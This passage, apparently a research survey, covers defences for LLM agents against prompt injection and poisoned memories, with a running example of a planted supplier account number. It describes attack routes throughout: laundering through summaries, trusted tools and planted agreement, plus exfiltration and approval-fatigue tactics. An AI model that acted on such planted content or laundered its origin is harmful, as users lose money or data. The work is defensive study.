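FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted results in variables. The model receives only a variable name, such as #read_emails_0, and requests a Slack message with that name as its content. The software inserts the emails after the model has chosen the tool and recipient, so those choices depend only on the user's request. A policy can require trusted labels for the tool and recipient and still allow untrusted text in the message body.

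Some tasks require a model to read untrusted text, for example to summarise it. FIDES gives that job to a separate model that has no tools and must answer in a fixed format. If the format is yes or no, an attacker can influence only one bit, which is too little to carry an instruction. A policy may therefore let the agent use the answer in a consequential action.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants prompt injections in the data for everyday agent tasks, such as paying a bill. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack. It also completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner under policy enforcement when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. Without the policy checks, practical attacks worked on every planner, including FIDES, so the protection comes from enforcing the labels rather than from hiding text in variables.

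CaMeL, a design by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, also separates planning from reading. According to Tallam and Miller, a privileged model turns the user's request into a plan written in a restricted form of Python, and a quarantined model extracts values from untrusted content. Each value carries a record of its origin and who may access it, and every tool call must pass a policy check. By default, CaMeL refuses any call whose arguments derive from untrusted data, even indirectly. Tallam and Miller report that it completed 67% of AgentDojo tasks under this policy. They also estimate that the extra model could add more than ten seconds to a task involving ten emails.

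Both designs are good at stopping untrusted text from changing the agent's program, meaning which tools it calls and in what order. But a false value can do harm without changing the program. Suppose the user asks the agent to look up the supplier's account number online and pay the invoice. The correct plan is to search, extract the number and pay. The quarantined model correctly extracts 4471 from the attacker's page, and the agent follows the plan exactly, sending the payment to the wrong account.

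FIDES and CaMeL can stop this payment if the policy requires a trusted account number. A policy that protects only the choice of tool would allow the payment. The policy can't require trusted data for every argument, because the agent could then never forward an email. If the policy allows untrusted text in messages, the agent may send a colleague a summary containing 4471, and the colleague may make the payment. A yes-or-no answer can also be false, for example when the question is whether the supplier has changed banks.

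*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what influenced an action from what supports a claim, and notes that a false memory can cause an action without supporting any claim. Provenance labels track influence, so they can show that the payment depended on the web page but not whether the page was right.

### How an untrusted label gets lost

FIDES discards its labels when a run ends, as *MemLineage* points out, so they do not protect a memory that the agent uses weeks later. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) gives an example using the memory system Mem0. On the first day, an agent stores a document with a confidential revenue forecast of $84.6 million. On the fourth day, the user asks for an operations report, and the agent retrieves the figure and includes it. A tracker that covers only the second session records an ordinary retrieval and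 an ordinary report, with no link to the original document.

A system that has lost the labels showing where its memories came from must treat them all alike. If it treats them all as trusted, the supplier's false account number becomes trusted as soon as the first session ends, but otherwise the agent must ask again before acting on the user's own saved preferences.

Labels can also go wrong while the system is still keeping them. Louck identifies three laundering routes:

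- **The agent's own summary.** The agent rewrites the web page as a note, and the system records the agent as the source.
- **A trusted tool that repeats attacker content.** The agent passes the page to a translation tool, which returns the account number. The system then labels the number as output from a trusted tool.
- **Planted items that appear to agree.** The attacker puts the number on three websites, and the system treats the three resulting notes as confirmation.

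The propagation rule deals with all three cases if the system applies it to every input. The agent's note takes the trust level of the page. Louck gives a tool's output the lowest level of any argument or memory used in the call, since the system usually cannot inspect what happens inside the tool. Three untrusted notes that agree remain untrusted, because the rule takes the lowest of their levels, which are all zero. In Louck's design, a memory can gain authority only through independent trusted sources or the user's approval of a specific action.

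Tools that store data are harder to cover. Suppose the agent saves 4471 in the company's contact database and looks up the supplier there a month later. The only input to the second call is the supplier's name, which is trusted, so the rule for tools would allow the result to be labelled trusted. To prevent this, the database must keep the label with the number, or the agent must not write untrusted values to it. The formal model behind FIDES takes the first approach and labels the data that tools write as well as the data they return, but it keeps these labels only until the run ends.

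### Signing each memory

The simplest protection for stored provenance is a signature. Sharma (2026), in *SMSR*, has the memory system compute a tag whenever it writes an entry:

tag = HMAC(K, text ∥ session ∥ time)

The symbol ∥ joins the pieces, and K is a secret key that stays on the server. HMAC is a standard cryptographic function whose output nobody can feasibly predict without the key. When the system retrieves an entry, it recomputes the tag and discards the entry if the result does not match the stored tag. An attacker who guesses a tag has at most a 2⁻²⁵⁶ chance of being right.

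Sharma tested this on 15 questions about a fictional company's policies, such as how large an expense an employee may approve without the finance chief. False policies inserted directly into the database changed the answers in 93–100% of scenarios without the tags and in none with them. But in the supplier example, the attacker cannot write to the database. The agent saves the false note itself, so the note receives a valid tag. When Sharma's false entries had valid tags, the attacks again succeeded in 93–100% of scenarios.

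SMSR therefore adds a vote. For each question, it retrieves 20 memories with valid tags, draws five of them at random and has the model answer from those five. It repeats the draw five times and returns the majority answer. If one of the 20 memories is false, each draw includes it with probability 5/20 = 0.25. The false answer needs at least three of the five draws, so its chance of winning is at most

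10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ ≈ 0.104

In 450 trials, the attack succeeded 8.0% of the time, a little below this limit. In another test, the agent wrote the false memory itself during a conversation, and the vote cut the attack's success rate from 65.3% to 5.3%. The protection weakens quickly as the attacker adds memories. With three false memories among the 20, the limit rises to 68.4%.

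The vote needs ten model calls per question instead of one. It can also discard true facts, because a fact that appears in one of 20 memories is included in only a quarter of the draws. In one test, accuracy on ordinary questions fell only from 90% to 85%, but the store had ten memories, so each draw contained half of them. The vote also relies on a model that sorts each answer into correct, malicious or neither. For a supplier's account number, that model would need another source to know which answer was correct.

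### Recording what a memory came from

A signature identifies the writer of a memory but not the material the writer used. MemLineage stores each entry with its writer's signature and with links, called derivation edges, to the memories and documents that were in the context window when the agent wrote it. The system checks signatures and labels when it retrieves an entry and checks the labels again before a sensitive action.

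Every edge has a weight between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the earlier item influenced the new one. An untrusted label passes along an edge only if the weight is above a threshold, τ. Setting every weight to 1 gives the ordinary propagation rule. Alternatively, a second language model can score each item's influence, so that a memory is not labelled untrusted because of an untrusted page that did not influence it.

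The main evaluation used scripted versions of three memory attacks. All three succeeded without a defence. Signatures alone stopped one, and MemLineage stopped all three. The test did not use a language model, so it shows that the rules work as designed but not how often attacks succeed in practice.

A smaller test with live models was closer to the supplier example. In the first session, the agent summarised an outside vendor's document and saved the summary. In the second, it retrieved only the summary. GPT-5.3-Codex then made the unsafe tool call in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none with MemLineage. Given the small sample, the true rate with MemLineage could be as high as 16%.

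The influence scores can fail over a long chain of rewrites. *MemLineage* simulates a scoring model that gives the first rewrite a weight of 0.9 and each later one 0.7 times the previous weight, so the next four weights are 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With τ = 0.3, the untrusted label survives four rewrites and disappears at the fifth. By default, the system trusts a memory with no strong link to an earlier item, so an agent that saved the false account number and then condensed its notes once a week would trust the number after the fourth weekly summary.

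The label can disappear sooner if the agent fails to record an edge linking a memory to its source, or if the scoring model rates the attacker's page too low when it is mixed with a lot of trusted material. A stricter setting refuses any sensitive action based on a memory with no recorded source. This closes the first gap, but it also blocks sensitive actions based on a reminder the user saved directly, because that memory has no earlier source either, so the user would have to confirm the action again.

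### Reconstructing influence after the action

NeuroTaint, built by Cai and colleagues, does more of its work after the agent has finished, when it audits each consequential action in the log. It saves a taint label (a mark for data from an untrusted source) with each memory and keeps a graph of tool calls and memory operations across sessions.

The audit first checks for direct copying. NeuroTaint adds a unique code to the results from each untrusted source, and if that code appears in an action's arguments, the text must have come from that source. It also checks for shared strings of text. Next, it uses embeddings to compare the meaning of the source and the arguments, first for the whole document and then for a few sentences at a time, since a whole-document comparison can miss a short planted passage in a long page.

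If these checks find nothing, NeuroTaint gives a language model two versions of the agent's history, one with the source and one with a neutral replacement. The model predicts whether the agent would have taken the same action in both. In the supplier example, the replacement might be "No relevant information found", and the model would predict whether the agent would still have paid account 4471. This check can detect influence that leaves no trace in the arguments, such as a page that leads the agent to use a different tool. The result is only a prediction, because NeuroTaint does not run the task again.

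Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, their own benchmark of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. The untrusted source influences the action in 200 of the scenarios. NeuroTaint detected 187 of these and raised 16 false alarms, while FIDES detected 108 and raised 106. The table gives recall, in per cent, by the main evidence needed to detect the influence.

| Main evidence | Scenarios | NeuroTaint | FIDES |
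|---|---|---|---|
| Unique code copied exactly | 15 | 100 | 60 |
| Shared text | 45 | 100 | 80 |
| Similar meaning | 85 | 88.2 | 47.1 |
| Short passage in a long document | 15 | 100 | 40 |
| Changed decision without copied content | 40 | 92.5 | 42.5 |

The comparison is a little unfair to FIDES, which treats any path from an untrusted source to an action as a sign of influence. Costa and colleagues designed it to block risky calls before they run, when possible influence is enough reason to refuse. TaintBench counts that caution as a false alarm if the source had no effect.

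In ten of NeuroTaint's 13 misses, the evidence was similarity of meaning, which repeated paraphrasing or a delay in memory had weakened. NeuroTaint found only seven of the ten cases of influence in the scenarios built on Mem0, its lowest score on any framework. Most false alarms came from actions that resembled the untrusted source because they were on the same topic or the model already knew the information.

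An audit takes about a quarter of a second per run on average, which is fast enough to do routinely. But in the supplier example, the audit would happen after the payment, so it could help explain the loss but not prevent it.

### When almost everything becomes untrusted

Careful propagation can mark trusted information as untrusted. In the supplier example, the weekly summary included payment terms that the user had typed, but these became untrusted because another line of the summary came from the web. Researchers call this over-tainting or label creep.

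Untrusted status can spread quickly from old memories to new ones. Suppose 5% of an agent's memories are untrusted, and the agent has ten randomly chosen memories in its context window whenever it writes a new one. The chance that at least one of the ten is untrusted is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, so about 40% of new memories also become untrusted. These then enter later context windows. Once 40% of the whole store is untrusted, the chance for each new memory is over 99%. Real retrieval favours related memories, which would slow the spread between topics but not within a single topic, such as supplier details.

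An agent in this state would have to ask the user to approve nearly every consequential action. Tallam and Miller warn that people who receive too many security prompts start approving them without reading. They propose sorting actions by risk. Reading public or internal data would need only a basic check, changing the user's own files would need a quick confirmation if the change used untrusted data, and making a payment would need the full checks and further approval. This reduces the number of prompts but does not make the labels more precise.

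FIDES addresses over-tainting by keeping untrusted text in variables, outside the main model's context window. The agent could apply the same idea to the weekly summary by writing each line in a separate model call, using only the memories relevant to that line. The payment terms could then stay trusted while the account number remained untrusted. Writing all the lines in one call and labelling them separately afterwards would be less safe, because the untrusted note would have been in the model's context for every line.

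Costa and colleagues describe another remedy, from work by Siddiqui and colleagues, that first estimates which inputs influenced a response. The model then generates the response again from those inputs alone, and the result takes only their labels. The second generation requires more computation, but it makes the method safer than influence scores alone. If the estimate wrongly leaves out an untrusted page, the page cannot affect the final wording because it is no longer in the context window. In MemLineage, a wrong score removes the page's label but leaves its influence in the memory.

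A system can also check only the labels that matter for an action. *MemLineage* compares two checks on 13 legitimate tasks, including bank transfers and emails, that mixed trusted and untrusted material. A check on the whole context refused all 13. A check on each sensitive argument, such as the recipient of a payment, blocked every value the attacker had supplied and still allowed nine of the tasks to be completed, in some cases by replacing the attacker's value with one from a trusted bill. In the bank transfer cases, it still blocked payment when the payment details came only from outside sources, as it would with a new supplier whose account number the agent had found only on the web.

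## Blocking actions that rest on untrusted memories

A payment tool that refused every account number from an outside source would protect the user from the false 4471, but the user could never pay a new supplier whose bank details are only on the web. Louck's defence, TMA-NM (Tamper-evident Memory Authority, Non-Malleable), allows such a payment only if independent trusted sources confirm the number or the user approves that exact payment.

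### From the web page to the payment

TMA-NM relies on a software monitor that runs outside the language model. When the agent writes a memory, the monitor records where the content came from and fixes what the agent may use the memory for. A memory from the user or a trusted tool can support a consequential action, while the agent's own notes can inform its answers. The agent can't use a memory from an untrusted outside source to authorise any action, but it may still mention the memory in an answer along with its source.

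The propagation rule described earlier keeps the restriction on the content through every rewrite. A tool must also be on an approved list before its output can count as trusted.

Before a consequential action, the monitor picks out the value that matters for security, such as the payee's account number. It then applies these tests in order:

1. If no untrusted memory supplies the number, allow the payment.
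2. If at least two independent trusted sources confirm the number, allow it.
3. If the user has approved this exact payment, use up the approval and allow it.
4. Otherwise, refuse.

In the supplier example, the agent retrieves its note about the account ending in 4471. The note came from a web page, so the payment fails the first test. The company's accounting system still lists the account ending in 0926, so it doesn't confirm the new one. The monitor refuses the payment unless the user approves it. If the supplier had changed banks, and both the accounting system and the bank's own check of the payee confirmed 4471, the payment would go through without the user's approval.

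The user's approval is a token that covers the tool, the account number, the amount and the time, and includes a random number so that it can be used only once. An approval to pay £500 to account 0926 cannot be used to pay account 4471, or to pay 0926 again next month. If the agent changes the account number after the user has approved it, the approval is void.

A line such as "[Finance-verified]" on the attacker's page has no effect, because the monitor counts confirmations only by their recorded origin. The monitor also logs every decision in a hash chain. Each entry includes a short code computed from the previous entry, so altering an old entry breaks the chain. The log does not prevent attacks, but it can help explain how an attack happened.

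### What the proofs establish

Louck calls a defence malleable if laundering can raise the trust it gives a memory. Let D(x) be the trust level that the defence assigns to memory x, and let τ be any sequence of laundering steps. The defence is malleable if, for some x and τ,

D(τ(x)) > D(x)

A system that labels a web page untrusted but labels the agent's paraphrase of it trusted is malleable.

To study such defences, Louck modelled the cycle of writing, retrieving and acting in TLA+, a language for specifying systems precisely. A program called TLC then checked every state the model could reach. The model has three memory slots, at most two sessions and a threshold of two confirming sources. The security property is that no memory of untrusted origin authorises a consequential action without enough independent trusted sources or a fresh approval from the user. The checks gave three results:

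- A gate that decides from a memory's content, or from a derivation edge that laundering can change, violates the property. TLC found an attack in three steps: write an untrusted memory, paraphrase it, act on it.
- A gate without origin binding at write time also violates the property, so this binding is necessary within the model.
- TMA-NM satisfies the property in all 3,270 reachable states.

A real agent has far more than three memories, so Louck extended the third result using an inductive invariant, a condition that stays true after any single step if it was true before. TLC confirmed this for every state of the small model that meets the condition, including states the system could never reach. Louck then argued by hand that the result holds for any number of memories and sessions, because no step depends on how many slots there are. Writing fills only an empty slot, and paraphrasing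 changes only text and edges, which the gate does not use. Raising a memory's authority requires the confirming sources, and acting requires passing the gate. The argument is convincing, but the general case still lacks a full machine-checked proof.

The gate's condition for allowing an action is the security property itself, so the proof mainly rules out indirect ways around the gate. The first result applies only to derivation tracking that can lose an edge or wrongly mark it as trusted. It does not cover a system that always passes on untrusted labels, which Louck counts as an instance of his own design. The proofs therefore support provenance tracking in which rewriting a memory cannot erase its origin.

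All of this assumes that the labels are correct. Karunanidhi proposes a defence that assumes attackers can't raise the trust level of what they write, but cites the laundering argument as a sign that this assumption "is not free".

### Results on eight models

The main benchmark tested eight models from six companies on scenarios from 12 areas, including finance, payroll and healthcare. Some attacks were direct, and others used one of the three laundering routes (summary, trusted tool or planted agreement). The table gives percentages pooled across the models.

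| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundered attacks that succeeded | Corroborated legitimate actions allowed | Uncorroborated legitimate actions allowed without asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| Content scoring | 0 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| Derivation tracking | 0 | 47 | 100 | 0 |
| Single-session flow control | 84 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| TMA-NM | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

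TMA-NM stopped all 192 attacks on each route, which is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to 2%. It allowed every corroborated action that the undefended agent allowed. The drawback, shown in the last column, is that every legitimate action without corroboration needed the user's confirmation.

Louck wrote the rules for the competing defences, and these rules largely determine their scores. The row for single-session flow control represents designs like CaMeL and FIDES. Its rule authorises anything the agent retrieves, on the assumption that stored memories are clean, so it scores the same as no defence. The rule for derivation tracking, modelled on MemLineage, classes a memory as trusted when its source is unclear. Both rules reflect real limitations, but the benchmark didn't run CaMeL, FIDES or MemLineage themselves.

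A fairer version of derivation tracking might refuse to act when the source is unclear. In a smaller test with three models, Louck compared this policy (default-deny) with the original one (default-allow). Both policies stopped all direct attacks and all attacks that used planted agreement. The table gives the other results in per cent.

| Policy | Attacks through the agent's summary | Attacks through a trusted tool | Legitimate actions allowed, source clear | Legitimate actions allowed, source unclear |
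|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default-allow | 78 | 74 | 100 | 100 |
| Default-deny | 0 | 74 | 100 | 0 |
| TMA-NM | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Default-deny stops the summary attack, because the summary has no clear link to a trusted source, but not the tool attack, because the link there leads to a trusted tool. TMA-NM can allow legitimate actions with an unclear derivation because its monitor recorded the origin separately. An agent that started using TMA-NM with a store full of unlabelled memories would have no such record, so its developer would have to choose between the same two defaults.

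In an ablation, Louck removed one mechanism at a time. Without origin binding, attacks succeeded as often as with no defence: 44% for blatant attacks, 28% for disguised ones and 22% for those written with knowledge of the defence. Without corroboration, no attacks succeeded, but the agent's score on legitimate tasks fell from 96% to 77%. Removing the log changed neither the attack success rates nor the task score. The security therefore comes from origin binding, and corroboration serves to let useful outside information through.

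The gate follows a fixed rule, so the zeros in these tables mostly confirm that the code implements it. Tests with less control over the surrounding system are better evidence of whether memories keep their labels in practice. Mem0, for example, rewrites and merges what it stores, which could separate a memory from its label. Louck kept the labels in the monitor's own record rather than in the stored text. Over 96 episodes with six models, attacks succeeded 50% of the time without the defence and never with it, and the agent completed the same 95 of 96 legitimate actions either way.

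TMA-NM also blocked all 1,152 attempts based on four attacks from other researchers, which had succeeded 38% of the time on undefended agents. One of these attacks, Trojan Hippo, plants a memory that later sends private data to the attacker. It succeeded 78% of the time both with no defence and with derivation tracking. No trusted record conflicted with the attacker's address, so the derivation rule did not block the attack.

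Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *BMA*, found that a similar gate prevents most of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. The attacker edited one passage of a low-trust report, which the agent's memory system then turned into a general procedure. In one case, a report about a single cancelled booking led the agent to cancel bookings before checking the customer's identity. The gate blocks any action on a list of critical actions unless a trusted endorsement or standing policy covers it. It reduced the share of attacks that demonstrably worked through the intended memory from 18.8% to 2.0%, or to 3.7% when the attacker had prepared for the gate. Success on legitimate actions fell from 95.9% to 92.1%. When the agent was told where its memories came from but no gate blocked its actions, 11.0% of the attacks still succeeded, so much of the benefit comes from enforcement.

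### When the label is wrong

The monitor has to distinguish text that came from the user from other text, but some widely used agents label both as user messages. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. Every time, the software inserted the model's summary of the earlier conversation as a user message. A monitor that trusted all user messages would therefore trust any web text that the summary repeated.

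The researchers tested how this affects Progent, a defence that reads the user's request and works out which actions to permit. The user first gave their landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. The attacker had written the notice, which stated a different account number as plain data and contained no instruction. After compaction had reduced the conversation to a summary, the user asked the agent to pay the month's rent. When Progent worked from the summary, its policy permitted a payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases, or 59% when a stronger model wrote the policy. The policy never permitted that payment when Progent worked from the user's own words. In another test, an agent restricted by the summary-based policies paid the attacker in 33 of 80 sessions.

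Fei and colleagues fixed this by attaching a cryptographic tag to each user message on arrival and carrying the message unchanged through compaction. The agent still reads the summary, but Progent receives only the tagged messages. In 40 attacked sessions, no attacker's action went through while the agent was reading the summary. Their gate also checks that no messages are missing or out of order, because a genuine message can mislead if a later one is missing. For example, the user might tell the agent to use the new account and then cancel the instruction. If the cancellation were lost, a check of origin alone would still accept the original instruction because the user wrote it.

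Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, measured the effect of labelling errors on a gate like TMA-NM. Their gate, PPMF, requires a recorded confirmation from the user before any purchase, message, deletion or change of password. If the label is missing, PPMF treats the memory as untrusted. With 20% of the labels missing, no attack got through, but the success rate for legitimate actions fell to 81%. Wrong labels, however, let attacks through about as often as the labels were wrong. When the researchers forged 10% of the confirmations, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, and when they marked 10% of the actions as less risky than they were, 11.2% did.

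### When two sources are really one

Corroboration is useful only if the attacker can't control the sources. Louck treats two trusted sources as independent if they have separate cryptographic identities, different administrators and no shared supplier of data. He tested this with three models by letting the attacker take over trusted sources and make them confirm a false value. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded. The last column shows the results for a monitor that also checks whether the sources belong to the same administrative domain.

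| Sources under the attacker's control | Confirmations required | Monitor that only counts sources | Monitor that checks domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Two, independent | 2 | 67 | 67 |
| Two, same domain | 2 | 67 | 0 |
| Two, independent | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The 67% is close to the success rate of laundered attacks on undefended agents, which suggests that the gate stopped nothing once the attacker had two independent confirmations. Requiring three confirmations restored the protection, but an attacker with three sources would presumably defeat that too.

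The result for a single compromised source covers only the case where a false number comes from an untrusted memory and the compromised source confirms it. If an attacker takes over the accounting system and changes the supplier's number there, no untrusted memory is involved, so the payment passes the first test and the monitor never requires a second source. Louck states that values from a trusted tool need no confirmation. A company worried about tampering with its own records would have to require corroboration for values from those records too.

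Sources run by different administrators can also share an error. Suppose an accounts clerk receives the attacker's email and enters 4471 in the accounting system, and a colleague copies the number from there into the purchasing system. Even if different companies run the two systems, both entries depend on one email, and checking administrative domains would not reveal this. Louck identifies such hidden dependencies as a remaining risk and suggests mapping where each source gets its data.

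Raising the number of sources that must confirm a value makes hidden dependencies less dangerous, but the agent then asks the user more questions. In a test with different thresholds, the agent acted automatically only when enough sources confirmed the value to meet the threshold. Louck recommends two confirmations for routine, reversible actions, three or more for actions such as large payments, and the user's fresh approval for the most serious. A small supplier's bank account may have only one trusted record or none, in which case the agent has to ask the user under any of these thresholds. Nobody has yet measured how often two independent sources are available for the things people ask agents to do.

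### Which memory supplied the value

The monitor also has to work out whether the account number in a payment came from an untrusted memory. It can read the number from the tool call, but the model may have had 15 memories in its context window when it chose that number. One of Louck's supporting studies used text matching, which he acknowledges an attacker could evade by disguising the value. A web page might spell out the digits as words, or put the two halves of the number in different places. The agent could save the halves as separate notes and later join them.

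Such errors help the attacker. If the monitor finds no untrusted memory containing 4471, the payment passes the first test and goes through. Even the after-the-fact audit by Cai and colleagues missed 13 of 200 cases.

Treating the number as untrusted whenever the context window contained any untrusted memory would catch the disguised number, but it would also cause over-tainting. Louck favours attaching the label to the value itself and carrying it through each step, as CaMeL and FIDES do within a session. He leaves a full version for agents with memory to future work.

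A planted memory can also cause a harmful action without supplying the payee. For example, an attacker could plant a memory that the company pays a certain supplier's invoices as soon as they arrive, without waiting for the goods. The agent might then pay the correct account for goods that never come. A gate that checks only the account number would allow this payment. To stop it, the policy would have to cover the decision to pay as well as the payee. FIDES can do this by requiring that untrusted data did not influence the choice of tool.

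### Users who approve too much

When corroboration is missing, the defence depends on the user. The benchmark counted an attack as blocked if the gate withheld the action pending confirmation, and no simulated user then approved the false payment, but real users sometimes would.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's proposed actions. Half of the 960 proposals broke a restriction the user had set, such as a rule to send an auditor only summary totals. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt.

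| Prompt | Harmful actions approved (%) | Legitimate actions approved (%) | Median time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0 | 91.7 | 16.3 |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3 | 90.0 | 23.4 |
| Exact details, the restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5 | 87.5 | 38.6 |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated and linked to the steps behind it | 24.2 | 85.8 | 33.2 |

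The approval in TMA-NM is tied to the exact payment, so it most resembles the second prompt. For a rough estimate, suppose the agent attempts 68% of laundered attacks, as in the benchmark without a defence, and the gate sends each attempt to a user. If users approve 43.3% of them, about 29% of the attacks succeed (0.68 × 0.433). With the fourth prompt, the figure would be about 16%. Both are much lower than 68% but far from zero. The true figures could be higher or lower. Participants may have been unusually alert because every other request they saw was harmful, and they were judging someone else's invented tasks. The difference between the last two prompts was small enough to be due to chance.

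In the supplier example, most users couldn't spot the problem from a prompt that only reads "Pay £2,400 to the account ending in 4471?", because few people remember their suppliers' account numbers. The monitor could also show that the number came from a web page the agent read three weeks ago, and that the company's last payment to the supplier went to an account ending in 0926. That would give the user a good reason to telephone the supplier.

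Frequent permission prompts make users less likely to check each one carefully. *Let the Agent Do It?*, a 2026 study of software practitioners, describes one participant clicking through repeated prompts without looking at them closely, and cites a figure that users approve 93% of the permission prompts in Claude Code. That rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are probably legitimate, but it means users get very little practice at refusing.

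Letting users set rules in advance may not solve this. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day. Some set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which put off the decision. Under these rules, 148 actions that went beyond the user's request still ran, and users had approved 133 of them when asked. The agent initiated these actions without an outside attacker, but a user deciding about a planted account number would face much the same prompt.

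A gate like TMA-NM can increase or reduce the number of approval requests, depending on what it replaces. Many agents already ask for approval before every consequential action. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, counted the approvals needed for the tasks that agents completed on the AgentDojo benchmark. With the model o3-mini, an agent that always asked needed about 48. Adding provenance labels and asking only when an action broke the policy reduced this to 32, and FIDES reduced it to 19. However, any such gate adds interruptions compared with an agent that never asks.

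Kolluri and colleagues reduced the number of approvals further with Prudentia, a planner that takes the policies into account when it chooses its steps. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about 19 approvals, compared with 37 for FIDES. It can also ask the user to endorse a whole document instead of approving each action based on it. For an email that lists ten tasks, the user would give one endorsement instead of ten approvals.

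Endorsing a whole email saves time but gives up some of the protection that Louck gets from approving one exact payment. A user who endorses an email because its task list looks sensible also endorses an account number in its last paragraph. If the agent saved that number to persistent memory with a trusted label, the risk could last for months. An endorsement would be safer if it covered only the current task and expired when that task ended.

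Sorting actions by risk, as Tallam and Miller propose, could also save the user's attention. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) describes a confirmation prompt that the software builds from the action it is about to perform. Routine actions that the user clearly requested need a single tap, while riskier ones bring up a more prominent warning. But according to *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers who labelled 125 agent actions as risky or not reached only moderate agreement.

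An attacker may also try to tire the user with approval requests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) mentions work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to cause approval fatigue. The rule in TMA-NM, as written, could make this easier. An attacker could publish the supplier's genuine account number on a web page that the agent is likely to save. An untrusted memory would then supply the number, so the accounting system's record alone would no longer be enough. The user would have to approve a payment that used to go through automatically. After a few months of approving correct numbers, the user might not look closely at a false one.

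### Answers that lead the user to act

TMA-NM controls what the agent does with its tools, but it doesn't stop an untrusted memory from influencing an answer. Louck reports that planted memories still biased answers at a high rate under every defence he tested, including his own. The agent can show the source next to a claim, but this helps only if the user reads it and takes it seriously.

Suppose the user asks for the supplier's account number, and the agent retrieves its note and answers that the number ends in 4471. The user then makes the payment by hand on the bank's website. The money goes to the attacker, but the gate had nothing to check because the agent took no consequential action. The same can happen without payment details if a planted memory praises one supplier and the user places an order on the agent's recommendation.

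The false number can also gain a trusted label if the user copies it from the answer into a message, such as "Pay this invoice to the account ending in 4471", because it then arrives through the user's own channel. In the threat model that Fei and colleagues use, text that a user pastes into a message counts as the user's. A monitor that follows this convention and doesn't connect the number with the old note would treat it as trusted input from an authenticated user and allow the payment.

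## Limiting the influence of untrusted memories on answers

An answer needs no tool call, so an action gate can't stop the agent from repeating the false account number to a user who then pays by hand. Barring untrusted memories from answers would prevent this, but it would also stop the agent from telling the user what it had read on the web or in an email, which is much of the reason people want an agent with memory. Most defences for answers therefore try to reduce the influence of untrusted memories without excluding them.

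### Adding trust to the ranking

One approach is to include trust in the score that decides which memories the model receives. Karunanidhi's memory system, Aegis, ranks memories by a weighted sum. Its two main terms are

score(m) = w_s · sim(q, m) + w_t · τ(m)

Here sim(q, m) is the cosine similarity between the request q and the memory m, and τ(m) is a trust value that depends on the memory's channel. This value is 0 for untrusted channels, 0.7 for the user's own conversations and 1 for the system itself. The weights w_s and w_t set how much similarity and trust count. The full formula has three more terms, including one for age, which cancel out when two memories differ only in similarity and trust.

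A planted memory p ranks above a trusted memory v if its advantage in similarity is large enough:

sim(q, p) − sim(q, v) > w_t · Δ / w_s

Δ is the difference in trust, here 0.7. The right-hand side is the margin within which trust can outrank similarity. Aegis shipped with w_t = 0.15 and w_s = 0.60, which gives a margin of 0.15 × 0.7 / 0.60 = 0.175. The planted memories in Karunanidhi's test reused wording from the questions and scored 0.32 higher in similarity than the genuine evidence, so the trust term was too weak to rank the genuine evidence above them. Karunanidhi then tried w_t = 0.35 and w_s = 0.45, which raised the margin to 0.35 × 0.7 / 0.45 = 0.544.

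| Set-up | Accuracy | Planted share of retrieved memories (%) | Questions with a planted memory ranked first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.850 | 0 | 0 |
| Attack, no trust ranking | 0.300 | 20.0 | 100 |
| Attack, w_t = 0.15 | 0.317 | 20.0 | 87 |
| Attack, w_t = 0.35 | 0.475 | 8.8 | 2 |

The weaker setting made no statistically significant difference (p = 0.80). It moved planted memories out of first place for some questions, but the model still received all three every time. The stronger setting recovered about a third of the accuracy lost to the attack.

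### When the needed memory is untrusted

In that test, the planted memories were the only untrusted ones, so the label showed which memories were false. Karunanidhi built two more stores for the same 120 questions to see what would happen without this match between untrusted and false memories.

In the first store, the attack was the same as before, but about a fifth of the conversation irrelevant to the answers was also labelled untrusted. As a result, about 94% of the untrusted memories were harmless. The second store contained no planted memories, but the exchanges that held the answers were labelled untrusted.

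| Store | Accuracy, no trust ranking | Accuracy, w_t = 0.35 | Evidence retrieved, no trust ranking (%) | Evidence retrieved, w_t = 0.35 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, harmless untrusted memories not needed | 0.317 | 0.700 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| No attack, needed evidence untrusted | 0.858 | 0.042 | 99.2 | 0 |

The rise to 0.700 is an upper bound on the benefit. The ranking removed every harmless untrusted memory from the results, but none of those memories contained an answer, so the agent lost nothing it needed and had less irrelevant text to distract it. In a real store, some untrusted memories would hold answers, and the ranking could remove those too.

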